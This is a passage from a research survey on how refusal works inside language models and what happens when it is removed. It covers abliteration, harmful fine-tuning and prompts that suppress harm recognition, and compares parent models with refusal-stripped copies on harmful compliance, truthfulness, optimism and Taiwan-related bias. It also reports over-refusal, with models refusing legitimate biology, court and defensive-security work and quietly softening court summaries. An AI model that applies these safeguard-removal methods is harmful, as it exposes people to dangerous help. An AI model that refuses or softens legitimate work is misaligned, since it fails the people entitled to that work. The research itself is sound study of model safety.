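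The evidence mostly favors the second. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the formatting that chat software adds after it. The prompts included harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests lay close to refused harmful ones. At the end of the formatting, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

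The second grouping could also have arisen because the model simply misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse without the added question. The refusal direction therefore seems to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm.

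This evidence is stronger for some models than others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test and found that the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of a Qwen model's answers. It reversed 23 percent of a Llama model's answers at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared the direction with random ones of equal strength.

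Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which had little effect on how the models represented harmfulness. A refusal-stripped copy may therefore still represent a request for help with a poisoning as harmful, much as its parent does, but help anyway. Someone who runs such a copy could monitor its activations and block the requests it represents as harmful. In a Qwen2 model, a detector built on this idea caught 75 percent of harmful requests phrased as persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot harmful content, caught 17.8 percent.

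Unmodified models can also recognize a harmful request without refusing it. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth* (2026), the model's activations at layer 20 already marked the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. The model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) detects harm about equally well in several languages but refuses more often in some than in others. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart at layer 9, while the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was much larger in the late layers. The cosine between the direction separating harmful from harmless requests and the direction of the refusal change never exceeded 0.10.

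Developers may be able to narrow the gap between recognizing harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) introduces a form of fine-tuning that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to defend against prompts written to get past refusals. The paper also reports that some of those prompts work by suppressing the harmfulness direction, so a model's recognition of harm can be disrupted too.

### When the two parts form

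If a model learns to recognize harm in pretraining and to refuse in post-training, that would help explain how someone can remove its refusals and leave the recognition intact. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a related property, the representation of moral content, through versions of OLMo-3 that its developers published from many stages of training. Early in pretraining, the cosine similarity between the representation's direction and its direction in the finished pretrained model was already 0.869, and it rose to 0.999. Post-training then rotated the representation by about 40 degrees, almost all of it in one stage, without making it any harder to detect.

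The refusal mechanism, by contrast, seems to come mostly from post-training. The pretrained model already had a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests, but its cosine with the eventual refusal direction was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees, though still above chance. According to Joad and colleagues, however, Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that pretrained models already refuse a good deal and that refusal directions from post-trained models also work in them, which suggests that post-training amplifies something already there. Both accounts could be partly right, since a direction can affect a pretrained model even if the model seldom uses it.

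### How thin the safety layer is

Qi and colleagues measured how strongly pretrained models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. They began each answer to a harmful instruction with the first few words of a refusal. This reduced the share of harmful answers from more than two thirds to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for Llama-2-7B and between 1 and 14.1 percent for Gemma-7B, depending on the words used. Post-training can therefore achieve most of its effect just by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

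Safety training does little to change what a model writes after its first few words. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal receives almost no correction for what it would write after a harmful opening. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful examples, its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

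"Thin" here refers to positions in the answer, not layers of the network, and it reflects how developers have trained models so far. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total as the standard method. The difference persisted well into the answer, with average suppression rising from 3.3 to 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100. The recognition of harm also doesn't fade as an answer goes on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn at various points in harmful answers and read the activations there. The activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly at later points in the answer.

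*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines how shallow the changes from fine-tuning can be, not just those that remove refusal, in models small enough to study in detail. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to count how often certain letters occurred in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b's on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a's. The model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one, and the evidence suggests that it did. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the network's basic computing units, restored its ability to count a's. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

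The researchers then trained models to write simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After 30 updates of training to bring twists back, between 44 and 88 percent of the stories had one, depending on the suppression method. A model whose pretraining data contained no twists reached 31 percent after the same number of updates. After 3,000 updates it reached 81 percent, about level with the others, so the ability that survived suppression mostly made relearning faster.

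Refusals fit this description well, since a model that refuses to explain a poison is usually still able to explain it. An uncensored fine-tune might also be a wrapper, with its parent's refusal mechanism largely intact underneath. But the result has limits, because the letter-counting model had an unusually convenient shortcut. When the researchers removed it and trained with larger updates, fine-tuning did change how a similar model counted. Fine-tuning tends to produce small changes when an existing ability is close to what the new task needs.

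### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning in one response

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which property to look for. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), short for "tuning contribution", instead measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's processing of a single prompt, whatever that contribution consists of. The method needs both the pretrained model and the fine-tuned one.

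Let x_l be the fine-tuned model's activations when they reach layer l. The researchers feed x_l into that layer of both models and compare the outputs, f_pre and f_fine:

pretraining part: P_l = f_pre(x_l)

fine-tuning part: F_l = f_fine(x_l) − f_pre(x_l)

The two parts add up to exactly what the fine-tuned layer produces, so the next activations are x_l + P_l + F_l. Adding up each part over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, gives the totals P and F. Then

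TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values in a list. If P were (6, −2) and F were (1, 1), TuCo would be 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.2.

P differs slightly from what the pretrained model would have computed by itself, because from the second layer on, the pretrained layers receive activations that fine-tuning has already altered. Running the two models separately and comparing their final activations instead would miss changes that a later layer cancels out.

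Nuti and colleagues checked the measure, TuCo, on nine models with up to 13 billion weights. In eight of them, a random chat prompt had at least an 89 percent chance of scoring higher than a random excerpt of web text, as one would expect if fine-tuning matters most in conversation. The fine-tuning part also affects behavior. Making it 25 percent stronger in a Llama 2 model raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 percent. Three kinds of prompt designed to defeat refusals all lowered TuCo, and in four of six models TuCo was usually lower when the model failed to refuse than when it refused.

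The arithmetic works for any two models with the same layers, so the parent could stand in for the pretrained model and the refusal-stripped copy for the fine-tuned one. If refusal is a separable switch, the modification should contribute noticeably when the copy processes a request about poison and hardly at all when it processes a request for a recipe. The size of the contribution doesn't show whether the answer changes, though, because a small contribution may turn a refusal into help and a large one may leave the answer as it was.

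### Intact representations and changed behavior

Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from three models and checked both their activations and their answers. On a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 57.5 percent to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100 percent to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent in Llama-3.1. A classifier applied to the activations could still identify moral content with 100 percent accuracy in all three, so that test alone showed no damage from the edit.

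The models also judged 48 moral scenarios. OLMo's accuracy rose from 75 to 79 percent and Qwen's fell from 87.5 to 81.2 percent, but random edits of the same size produced changes at least as large. Llama's accuracy fell from 75 to 60.4 percent, while random edits left it at about 74.7 percent. Llama's activations still contained the information needed to judge the scenarios, but the model made worse use of it.

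A further experiment by Reblitz-Richardson suggests why. He took pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied activations from one to the other. In OLMo, copying only the moral content reproduced 66 percent of the full effect on moral judgment but 24 percent of the effect on refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79 and 85 percent. If Llama's refusals draw on the same broad moral content as its judgments, an edit aimed at one is likely to disturb the other, much as removing a component weakened the overlapping property in the two-number example. The size of the gap in OLMo is uncertain because the experiment used only 42 pairs for that model.

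Even a shift in a model's activations away from refusal can be misleading. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers, and when Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that excused harmful requests, the model complied with 6 of 10 that it otherwise refused. Its activations also moved away from refusal, but they moved at least as far along about one in five random directions. The supplied text had therefore shifted the activations in many ways at once, and only the model's answers showed that it had stopped refusing.

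## Refusals and useful work before and after removal

The answers of a matched pair show how well the copy does the work as well as whether it still refuses.

### Comparing a model with its own copy

Unrelated models differ in size, training data and architecture as well as in how readily they refuse, so a gap between their scores could come from any of these. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, make this complaint about many earlier tests of AI models in software security. They treat a model's usefulness as a product:

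score = C × Q

where C is the share of requests that get a usable answer and Q is the average quality of the usable answers. Refusals lower C and lack of skill lowers Q, but the score alone doesn't show which of the two is low.

An experiment by Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, shows how misleading the product can be. They asked three models from one family to rewrite safe programs so that they contained a particular security flaw, because developers need such examples to train flaw detectors. They then removed the models' refusals and asked again. These are the results for a set of 20 programs, averaged over three runs:

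| Model size | Parent refuses | Parent succeeds | Copy succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion weights | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion weights | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 14 billion weights | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |

Someone who tested only the parents would have concluded that the smallest model was the best at this task and that the largest couldn't do it at all. The edit didn't improve the smallest model's results, because it hadn't refused any of these requests. Its apparent decline is within the variation between runs. When it failed, it often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. The middle-sized parent's success rate on the requests it didn't refuse, about 81 percent, was a fair guide to how its edited copy would do on all of them.

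Carleo and colleagues decided in advance to reject any copy that still refused too often or had become incoherent, so their results can't show how often removing refusals damages a model. They do show that removing refusals can expose a skill the model already had.

A matched pair isolates the effect of refusals only if nothing else differs, and published copies often differ in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes two false findings that looked publishable until the researchers checked their inputs. One arose because the two models' weights had been compressed differently, and the other because an outdated file controlled how a copy's prompts were formatted. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, add that "abliterated" is only the publisher's label and does not prove that the copy differs from its parent only in refusals.

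### Refusals of harmless requests

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request. Over-refusal gives people doing lawful work a reason to want a refusal-stripped copy.

Over-refusal is still common. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biology research prompts, three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of the legitimate prompts and 51.9 percent of the borderline ones, so its refusal rate did not rise with the risk.

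Refusals also distort measurements of skill. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Anthropic's Fable 5 with three models that refused at most 0.4 percent of the questions on the paper's text tests. Fable 5 refused far more, which lowered its scores because refusals counted as wrong answers. On one set of medical exam questions, it answered 96.6 percent correctly, not counting refusals, while the other models scored between 94.3 and 96.0 percent on the whole set. The questions Fable 5 refused may have been harder or easier than the rest, so these scores are not directly comparable. A refusal-stripped copy could help show how it would do on those questions, but Anthropic has not published the model's weights.

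Researchers can compare open-weight models before and after refusals are removed. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested 42 abliterated copies of ten parents on 350 harmless prompts, and refusals fell significantly in 41 of them. The edit failed in the other copy, which also refused 90.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 89.3 percent for its parent.

### Criminal cases at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court

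The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs models on its own computers to draft translations and short summaries. Its criminal cases contain detailed descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and models sometimes refuse to process them or add warnings that the staff don't need. A team from the company Surelio.ai and the court built a test from this work, described in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026). They turned the 100 most severe of 648 extracts from public rulings into 5,200 requests for translations and summaries in German, French, Italian and English. Each tested model answered every request three times, and three other models judged the answers by majority vote.

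Five parent models from different developers gave very different results. Llama 3.3 refused about 7 percent of the requests. Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings. Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it attached warnings to 26.5 percent of its translations, which a refusal rate does not count. Llama's refusal rate also varied with the requested language, from 13.6 percent for translations into French to 1.9 percent for those into German.

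None of this shows what removing refusals would do to any one model. For that, Wuhrmann and colleagues made an abliterated copy of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and tested the pair on the court's requests and on standard benchmarks:

| Measure | Parent | Copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court requests refused | 6.8% | 0% |
| Court requests answered with a warning | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 3.6% | 0% |
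| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Resisting popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 64.4 |

The three general benchmarks moved by less than one point. TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points, although nobody was trying to change how the model handles misconceptions. Translation quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.09 on a five-point scale.

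The HarmBench figures imply that the disagreement rate D between parent and copy is at least 41 percent on the harmful requests (55.5 − 14.5). D could be as high as 70 percent (55.5 + 14.5) if the two never gave a harmful answer to the same request.

Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested an abliterated copy of the same parent published by someone else, which gave harmful answers to 82.5 percent of the requests. By the same arithmetic, this copy and their own differ on at least 27 percent of the requests, although both come from the same parent and have had their refusals removed. One possible reason is that the researchers had tuned their own edit to the court's kind of request.

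The parent also left things out of work it agreed to do. A judge model marked 12.3 percent of its summaries as omitting or softening explicit details, against 3.7 percent of the copy's. These figures are uncertain because they come from a single judge, agreement among judges was poor on this question, and the two models' summaries differed in length. But when the researchers read summaries themselves, they found that the parent sometimes left out crucial details of an offense that the copy kept. For a court, such an omission may be worse than a refusal because it is harder to notice.

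Some of the over-refusal went away without any change to the weights. One sentence telling the parent model that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals on a sample of the requests.

### Finding and repairing flaws in software

People who defend software use much of the same vocabulary as people who attack it. Li and colleagues tested how this overlap affects Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) and Qwen3.6 (27 billion), comparing each model with a published abliterated copy. All the tasks were defensive, and each model received the same code and instructions as its copy.

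Refusals hardly mattered on the simpler tasks, where every model gave usable answers more than 90 percent of the time. The Gemma parent was slightly better than its copy at deciding whether code had a flaw (58.4 against 57.2 percent), and the Qwen parent was slightly worse than its copy (55.7 against 56.8 percent).

Both copies were better than their parents at finding the faulty line. The Qwen copy's first guess was right in 6.95 percent of cases, compared with 4.10 percent for its parent. A score for overlap with the lines marked as faulty rose from 2.08 to 3.91 percent. The relative gains are large, but both scores remained low.

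The gap was largest when the models had to write repairs, which Li and colleagues tested only with the Gemma pair. They took 59 flaws in Java programs and worded each request in three ways, for 177 tasks. The copy gave a usable answer in 67.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 29.9 percent for the parent. It produced a patch that could be applied to the program in 65.0 percent, compared with 24.9 percent, and one that compiled in 32.8 percent, compared with 9.0 percent. Only six of the copy's patches and two of the parent's passed every test.

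Most of the copy's lead came from requests that mentioned authorization or used security terms. When the request used ordinary code-review language, the parent gave usable answers to 32 of the 59 tasks and the copy to 40. Across the other two versions, one saying the work was authorized and the other using security terms, the parent gave 21 usable answers out of 118, while the copy gave 80, the same rate as before. When the request said the work was authorized, the parent gave usable answers to only 13 of the 59 tasks, down from 32 with the ordinary wording.

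The copy's advantage is therefore mainly in C, the share of requests that get a usable answer. Q is harder to judge. About 48 percent of the copy's usable answers compiled, against 30 percent of the parent's, but only 5 percent of the copy's and 4 percent of the parent's passed every test, and these percentages are based on a handful of patches. When requests used ordinary wording, the parent produced two fully successful repairs and the copy produced one.

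The parent did better in further tests in other programming languages, all with ordinary wording. It gave usable answers to 68 of 71 Python tasks and 62 of 65 C and C++ tasks, while the copy gave 61 and 54. The parent also succeeded at slightly more repairs, six against five in Python and seven against four in C and C++. One would expect these results if the edit had changed how the model reacts to security vocabulary and left its programming skill about the same or slightly worse.

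### Compliance without competence

Removing refusals can also make a model more willing to help with harm and barely more useful for legitimate work. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) erased the refusal direction in three small Qwen models as the models ran. The models' average score on 30 legitimate security tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.47 after a random edit. Their rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Training the same models on security tasks raised the task score to 0.87, so they could improve far more than they did from removing refusals. The compliance figures are rough because the test used only ten harmful requests and models of at most 3 billion weights.

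Results are mixed for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), two less restricted Gemma copies succeeded on 14.0 and 10.7 percent of security tasks, compared with 0.7 and 0 percent for their parents. Refusals alone can't explain the results. The same Gemma copies also did better on ordinary coding tasks, where a parent has little reason to refuse. A Qwen copy showed no such advantage on the security tasks, and an abliterated Llama copy did worse than its parent.

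Zabihi and Pelaseyed of Superagent Technologies compared DeepSeek and GLM models with copies modified to remove refusals, using two sets of security tasks. Three of the four comparisons showed no clear difference. In the fourth, the GLM copy solved 36 of 120 tasks and its parent solved 22. Zabihi and Pelaseyed had a model look for refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the two parents, and it found none. Some refusals may have occurred outside the excerpts, but there is no evidence that they explain the GLM copy's extra successes.

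### How much compliance, and who decides

The court researchers' copy refused none of the court's requests, but it gave no harmful answer to 44.5 percent of the requests in HarmBench. It may have refused some of those, or agreed and then written something useless.

Young's larger sample helps separate these two outcomes. Copies of the eight larger parents refused 32.3 percent of 972 harmful prompts on average, with rates for individual copies ranging from 0.6 to 90.1 percent. An automatic classifier judged 75.1 percent of the remaining answers harmful. Only about half of all responses were therefore harmful answers, close to the 55.5 percent in the court study. The test's length limit also cut many answers short, so a grader saw only their beginnings.

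The choice of grader matters more after removal than before it. Young counted refusals both by searching for typical phrases and by asking a judge model. The parents' refusal rate was 82.8 percent by phrase search and 80.2 percent by the judge. For the copies, the rates were 39.9 and 31.5 percent, and the wider gap came mostly from refusal phrases that appeared later in the answers. A copy can apologize or mention the law and then help anyway, and a phrase search will count that as a refusal. Agreement between the two methods fell from 0.73 to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

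Refusals also vary by chance. When Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each request three times to their five original models, 6.0 percent of requests drew a refusal or a warning every time, but 8.2 percent did so exactly once. Testing each request only once will misjudge many of these.

Chance also affects how a copy turns out. Young repeated the removals on two smaller parents, changing little besides the random seed, and the copies' refusal rates typically varied by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. One copy may therefore not behave like another, even when the same person makes both from the same parent in the same way.

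## Judgement, truthfulness and political bias after refusals are removed

A refusal-stripped copy also handles tasks that its parent would have done, such as weighing evidence, answering factual questions and describing disputed events. Most benchmarks test whether a model can find the right answer, but they reveal little about which way it leans when nobody knows the right answer, or when that answer is unpopular or politically awkward. Several studies compare matched pairs in these cases to look for side effects of removing refusals.

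### Betting on share prices

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Aleksander Fafuła used a task that none of his models ever refused. He runs a simulated, non-commercial fund that follows the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Language models write reports on a company and debate them, and another model, in the role of research director, bets on whether the share price will rise or fall in the coming week. Fafuła kept the reports and debates fixed and changed only the model that played the director. He tested a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and an abliterated copy of each. Every model judged 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, five times over:

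60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 decisions per model, or 21,600 in all

Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, which is why he chose them. If no model can do better than guess, a steady difference between parent and copy reflects inclination and not skill. The parents made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing once, so the copies had no refusals to lose on this task. Each decision also had to include a confidence between 0 and 1, a time horizon, and a sentence of criticism against the model's own bet. The copies differed from their parents as follows:

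| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessions ("although", "but") per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Bets with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

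Fafuła registered three predictions before he collected the data, and only the rise in optimistic bets was confirmed as planned. He also predicted that the copies would state low confidence less often, with 0.45 as the cutoff, but hardly any decision in any model fell that low. At a cutoff of 0.60, which he picked after seeing the data, the Gemma copy stated low confidence more often than its parent, in 30 percent of decisions compared with 16 percent. The copies did use fewer words of doubt, as he had predicted, but he treats this result as exploratory because he had not fixed the list of words in advance as promised. If concessions count as doubt, the Gemma copy expresses slightly more doubt than its parent. He had planned to record the length of the self-criticism but made no prediction about it.

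The Warsaw index of large companies rose by 15.4 percent over the period. This rise can't explain why the copies were more optimistic than their parents, since the market was the same for both. Even in weeks when the market fell, the copies were more optimistic than their parents, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

The Gemma copy seemed to be the better investor because it bet on rises more often than its parent, which helps when the market is rising. In those periods, the copy's bets on large companies earned an average of 0.57 percent a week, while its parent's lost 0.04 percent. When the market fell, the copy's bets lost 0.61 percent a week and the parent's gained 0.05 percent. None of the four models did better than buying the shares and holding them.

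A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its view was. The Gemma copy reported lower confidence more often than its parent, but all four models placed the same bet all five times in 91 to 95 percent of cases.

Fafuła argues that the uncensored copies aren't just speaking more freely, because nothing was holding the parents back on this task and freer speech should have raised confidence in both copies. The second reason depends on a very small average change in Gemma. His experiment also lacks a comparison with random edits of the same size, which Reblitz-Richardson found could change two models' moral judgments at least as much as removing refusals did. If each edit pushed a model's optimism up or down at random, there would be a one in four chance of both copies becoming more optimistic. The same person made both copies, by a procedure that is not fully public, and Fafuła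 tested them only in Polish and in one role. The shift in these two copies is well established, but the idea that removing refusals generally makes models optimistic is a guess that needs testing with more parents and more makers.

### Faults in the files

Fafuła nearly reported that the copy had stopped giving low-confidence answers. That result came from a pilot comparing a parent and a copy whose publishers had compressed the weights with different software. With uncompressed weights, the Gemma copy stated low confidence more often than its parent. In the pilot, five attempts at the same decision also disagreed in 45 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the main experiment.

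Another fault affected the main experiment. A published chat model comes with a template, a small file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. The Gemma copy came with an outdated template, which wrapped Fafuła's instructions in brackets and replaced the line breaks with stray symbols, while the parent received the instructions intact. He found the fault by checking how many tokens each model had received. He then discarded the run and collected all the copy's decisions again with the parent's template. For large companies, the rise in optimism was larger in the corrected data.

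A downloaded copy comes with its publisher's compression and template as well as the altered weights. The compression and template may make the copy behave differently from its parent for reasons unrelated to refusals. That difference counts toward the diversity of models in use, but it is a source of error when measuring what removing refusals does.

### Popular misconceptions

In June 2026 someone tested a widely used abliterated model to see what an ordinary user gets. It was a copy of a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights, and people had downloaded the copy about 216,000 times. It scored 83.78 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 84.44 percent for the original model. The 0.66-point loss is small enough that it may be noise. Accuracy fell by 1.42 points in the humanities and rose by 0.48 in a group of miscellaneous subjects.

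Scores on TruthfulQA fell much further. Its 817 questions, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body, have popular but false answers. In the version with one correct option, the parent chose it 40.27 percent of the time and the copy 34.52 percent, a loss of 5.75 points, or about 47 questions. Another version has several correct options and adds up the probability the model gives to them. The copy scored 51.39 on that version, 6.87 points below the parent. Arditi and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that TruthfulQA scores fell more than scores on other tests, and the Swiss court researchers' copy of Llama lost a similar amount.

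The edit may have been crude. The copy's publisher calls the method a crude proof of concept, and a rough edit could damage abilities that a careful one would spare. But the court researchers made and checked their own copy, and it also scored much lower on TruthfulQA and almost the same elsewhere. General damage ought to lower MMLU scores too. The June test did not include a careful edit of the same Qwen parent, which would help settle the matter.

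The copies may also have become more agreeable. The false answer to the question about juice fasts begins with a yes, and the correct one contradicts the idea in the question. Contradicting a user and refusing a request are both ways of saying no. If the refusal direction overlaps with a general tendency to say no, removing it would make the false answer more likely. Fafuła's result could have the same cause. He mentions a possible general shift towards positivity or agreeableness, which his task can't distinguish from optimism about shares.

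Researchers can test whether a model has become more agreeable or changed its view by asking it about pairs of opposite statements. Greater agreeableness makes "yes" answers more common for both statements in a pair, while a changed view makes them more common for one and less common for the other.

### Taiwan in two scripts

A study of political bias used such pairs. Models from China and elsewhere refuse some harmless political requests. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complied with every request for a flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles but refused all five about Xi Jinping. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship, which is an explicit refusal on political grounds, from soft censorship, which leaves things out, frames them selectively or rewrites history. Abliteration targets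 only refusals, so it could remove hard censorship and leave soft censorship in place.

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested this on questions about Taiwan. Ju-Chun Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and discloses that the reference answers match his own position. The parents were Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from a Chinese developer. Ko compared each with an abliterated copy on the same hardware, with the same software and settings. All four models were heavily compressed, to about two bits per weight.

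The test had 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen pairs concerned sovereignty, with one statement that fits the position of Taiwan's government, formally the Republic of China, and another that fits the position of the People's Republic of China in Beijing. Three concerned the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and three were controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Each model answered yes or no to every statement in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. The two Chinese versions had the same wording, because Ko made the Simplified version by converting the characters. The score for a pair is

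d = P(yes to the Taiwan-side statement) − P(yes to the Beijing-side statement)

A model that always takes Taiwan's side scores +1, and one that always takes Beijing's side scores −1. A model that says yes to everything scores 0, so agreeableness largely cancels out. These are the averages for the 16 sovereignty pairs:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bolt, parent | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
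| Bolt, copy | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, parent | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, copy | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The script of the question made a large difference. The Bolt parent gave a probability of 0.91 to "yes" when Ko asked in Simplified characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and 0.06 when he asked in Traditional ones. Its copy had almost the same gap between scripts, 0.51 compared with 0.53. Parents and copies all scored at least +0.92 on the controls in every script, so trouble reading Simplified Chinese doesn't explain the gap. Ordinary chatbots show this effect too. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives an example of ChatGPT describing the Uyghur people differently depending on the script.

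Removal did end the refusals. Ko also asked open questions, and the Qwen parent refused 26 of 243 times, while its refusal-stripped copy never refused. The parent refused 23 of the 27 questions about 1989, and none of its 27 answers mentioned that the army had fired on civilians. The Bolt parent had refused only once, so that pair had almost no refusals to remove.

The Bolt copy nevertheless became more agreeable. Ko asked it five direct questions in three versions each, and the probability of "yes" rose in all 15 cases. In Traditional characters, it rose from 0.22 to 0.51 for whether Taiwan is a country, and from 0.42 to 0.60 for whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The copy became more likely to agree with both opposing positions, and its overall scores rose by no more than 0.06. This is good evidence that abliteration can make a model more agreeable as a side effect, which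 makes agreeableness a more plausible explanation of the TruthfulQA results.

The Qwen copy changed differently. In Traditional characters, its average probability of answering "yes" to Beijing-side statements fell from 0.59 to 0.33 across the sovereignty and 1989 pairs, while its probability of answering "yes" to the other side's statements rose slightly. Its score on 1989 rose from about zero to between +0.42 and +0.67, depending on the version. A greater tendency to agree would have raised the probability of "yes" for both sides, so this looks like a real change of position. But the copy still accepted that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English.

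Ko concludes that script matters far more than removing refusals in both pairs. That is clearly true of Bolt, but in Qwen, removal raised the sovereignty scores by 0.21 to 0.34, about as much as the parent's gap of 0.29 between the scripts. Some of Qwen's change may not come from removing refusals, however. Ko found that 144 of the 1,223 blocks of weights he checked in one file differed between the parent and the copy, and that the copy stored 89 of those at higher precision. Fafuła's experience with his pilot makes such a mismatch hard to dismiss, and Ko lists it among his study's limitations.

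When Ko's questions called the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, every model's scores rose by 0.10 to 0.33, but the gap between scripts remained. For the Bolt parent, changing the name had a larger effect than removing refusals. A four-sentence instruction raised the Qwen copy's scores to at least +0.93 in all three versions and nearly closed the gap, but the instruction stated the facts that the test asked about. This result shows how easily a few sentences of context can override a model's usual answer, but little about what the model would say without them.

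### R1 1776

Unlike abliteration, which adds no new training text, an uncensored fine-tune can teach a model a different account of Taiwan or Tiananmen. The best-known political example is R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity made from R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's own models had become more restrictive from one version to the next. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports a test of 50 sensitive questions about China. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 fully answered 52 percent of them. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, fully answered 30 percent, and the May 2025 update of R1 fully answered 2 percent. The update mostly evaded the questions with official slogans rather than refusing outright, so its restrictions were largely soft. In English, it was slightly more open than the original R1.

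*R1dacted* (2025) also measured this difference and found that V3 censored about 13 percent of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers selected the prompts based on how R1 responded. Both results still suggest that a developer can add substantial political restrictions after pretraining.

Perplexity set out to remove the censorship in DeepSeek's R1. According to its *R1 1776*, human annotators and judge models checked the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. The company says the new model is fully uncensored and on a par with R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

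Outside assessments of R1 1776 were less favorable. In March 2025, China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* reported that the model handled most disputed topics with more nuance in English, but that its answers in Chinese were largely unchanged. The model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. The same month, a pseudonymous tester found that R1 1776 refused many requests in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. The tester suspected a "generalization failure", meaning that training in one language had not fully carried over to another.

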